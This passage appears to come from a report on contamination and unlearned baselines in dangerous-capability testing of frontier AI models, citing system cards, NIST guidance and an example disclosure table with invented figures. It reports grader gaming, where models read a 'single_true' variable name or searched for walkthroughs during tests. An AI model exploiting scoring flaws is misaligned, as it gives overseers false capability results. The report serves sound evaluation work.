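Many of the most important hazard tests are now tasks rather than questions. In one expert-supervised trial, Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a browser and another 12 to adapt it to the official release. UBD works only on multiple-choice questions, so it can't produce targets for a task like this.

Other unlearning methods can produce a copy that an evaluator can run as an agent, but small losses of ability compound over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the model completes each one 98% of the time. It finishes the task in 67% of attempts. If unlearning lowers the success rate at each step to 95%, the copy finishes in only 36% of attempts. A 3-point loss that would hardly show in a set of questions therefore lowers the task's completion rate by 31 points.

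A leak in an agent task may also be outside the model's weights. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases such as models searching the internet for walkthroughs of cyber exercises or looking up newer versions of code that contained the solution. A related problem is grader gaming, where a model exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. OpenAI found a clue in the files of one of its own biology tests. The model had to find which proteins bind to a target without being told how many did, but some versions of Astra worked out that there was only one from a variable name that included "single_true."

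The model comes across these clues during the test, so unlearning would not remove them and the remedy is to change the test. For ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking challenges, OpenAI used a version that stays offline throughout and doesn't let the model install software. NAAIMES (2026), guidance on automated evaluations published through Singapore's AI safety institute, excludes agent evaluations because they raise further questions about reliability, the software around the model and the isolation of the test environment.

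### Choosing the setting that gives the lower score

Unlearning methods, like the test-time method DeconIEP, have settings that can change the score substantially, and a developer who wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a low score. Choosing the forget set gives the developer similar freedom.

This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend any bias. Suppose the counterfactual score is 52, just above the threshold of 50, and the developer tries five settings. Each gives the right score on average, with a random error whose standard deviation is 4 points. The lowest of the five results will be about 47 on average. If the developer reports only that one, perhaps because it seems to have removed the most recall, the model will usually appear to be below the threshold.

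The developer can prevent this by choosing the setting on planted items before seeing any score on the hazard test. If several settings do equally well on the planted items, the cautious choice is to report the highest of their baselines. This biases the result upward by about as much as picking the lowest biases it downward, but overestimating a dangerous capability is less harmful than underestimating it. An outside evaluator could also choose the setting, but would need access to the weights.

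### What developers and public bodies do

OpenAI mostly deals with contamination by using tests that are unlikely to have leaked. The table gives some examples from Astra's system card.

| Test | Protection against leaks |
|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions and never published them |
| TroubleshootingBench | Scientists supplied procedures from their own laboratories and changed several steps of any they had adapted from a publication |
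| Effects of mutations on a human protein | The measurements are unpublished, and the scored set leaves out well-studied mutations |
| SRE-Bench, on reverse engineering | The 262 programs to analyze come from 19 privately developed ones |
| Rebuilt ExploitBench | It uses only vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff |

OpenAI continued this approach with GPT-6.2. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a new test based on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly.

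The rebuilt ExploitBench is the closest parallel to a counterfactual score. After Astra scored 100% on the original, OpenAI collected 20 newer vulnerabilities because of concerns about contamination. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, puts the model's score on the new set at 39%. The 61-point difference is not a reliable estimate of inflation, since the newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit and, with only 20 of them, the standard error could be as high as 11 points. But Astra still did much better than its predecessor on the new set and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported before. Together with the attacks it developed in expert-supervised trials, this was enough for OpenAI to place it at the Critical level without a precise estimate of inflation.

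Anthropic reports results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both benchmarks use known vulnerabilities, so recall could raise these scores too. In biology, Anthropic judged that the earlier Mythos 5 had not reached its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. If a judgment that close depended on an unlearned baseline, an error of a few points could reverse it. But it probably would not depend on one score. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on ruling single thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

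Google DeepMind has also moved toward a broader process. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) separates the assessment of inherent risk from the assessment of risk remaining after safeguards. A corrected score would belong in the assessment of inherent risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation as risk domains alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

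Government testers have also built new environments. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network designed to be secure. The institute didn't deliberately plant a way in, so there was no intended solution for a model to have memorized. Both Astra models still broke in. The institute had disabled their cyber safeguards, so refusals could not lower their measured ability.

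In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft meant to make benchmark results more valid, transparent and reproducible. The draft's practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes, so a developer could present an unlearned baseline without following them. No later version appears to be public.

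None of these developers or public bodies appears to have used unlearning to correct a dangerous-capability score. When they suspect a leak or want to avoid one, they can instead test the model they plan to release on new material. This material is expensive to produce, especially when it requires laboratory experiments, but it costs little compared with training a frontier model. An unlearned baseline would be most useful for an old benchmark that a developer needs to compare a new model with earlier ones and can't easily replace.

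### What a report should disclose

Outside reviewers depend on developers' reports to judge how a hazard test was done. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. A developer that relies on an unlearned baseline should disclose more than it would for an ordinary score, because readers also have to judge the unlearning. The table shows what such a report could contain, with invented entries for the model that scored 58.

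| Disclosure | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw score, baseline and threshold | 58, 45 and 50, on 200 items |
| Rule for the decision, and when the developer set it | Rule out the risk only if the baseline plus the largest known underestimate is below 50; set before testing |
| What the test measures | Laboratory troubleshooting, through questions that stand in for it |
| Material in the forget set | All 200 items, their paraphrases and published solutions |
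| Evidence of a leak | Copies of 60 items in the training data; search for paraphrases incomplete |
| Method and every setting tried | NPO at four strengths, with baselines of 45, 47, 51 and 53 |
| How the developer chose the setting | Smallest average error on half the planted items |
| Errors on the other planted items and on unseen items | From 9 points too low to 9 points too high |
| Refusals and invalid answers | 3% before unlearning, 11% afterward |
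| Score after brief training on unrelated text | 52 |
| Version tested and version for release | Unlearned copy of the helpful-only model; original model with safeguards |
| Tools available during the test | None; the released model can search the web |
| Result on fresh items | 51 on 80 new questions |

In this example, the baseline fails the developer's own rule, since 45 plus 9 is 54. Two of the four settings also gave baselines above 50. So did brief training on unrelated text, which suggests that some of the missing answers had only been suppressed. The rise in refusals and invalid answers could account for several points of the drop. The score on the fresh items is 51, with a standard error of about 5.6 points, so it doesn't rule out the risk either.

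Some of this information could be hazardous, particularly the questions and the training documents that answer them. A developer could publish the scores and error ranges and show the rest to a government institute or another trusted reviewer. The reviewer would also need access to the original model and the unlearned copy to check that they differ only in the ways the report describes.
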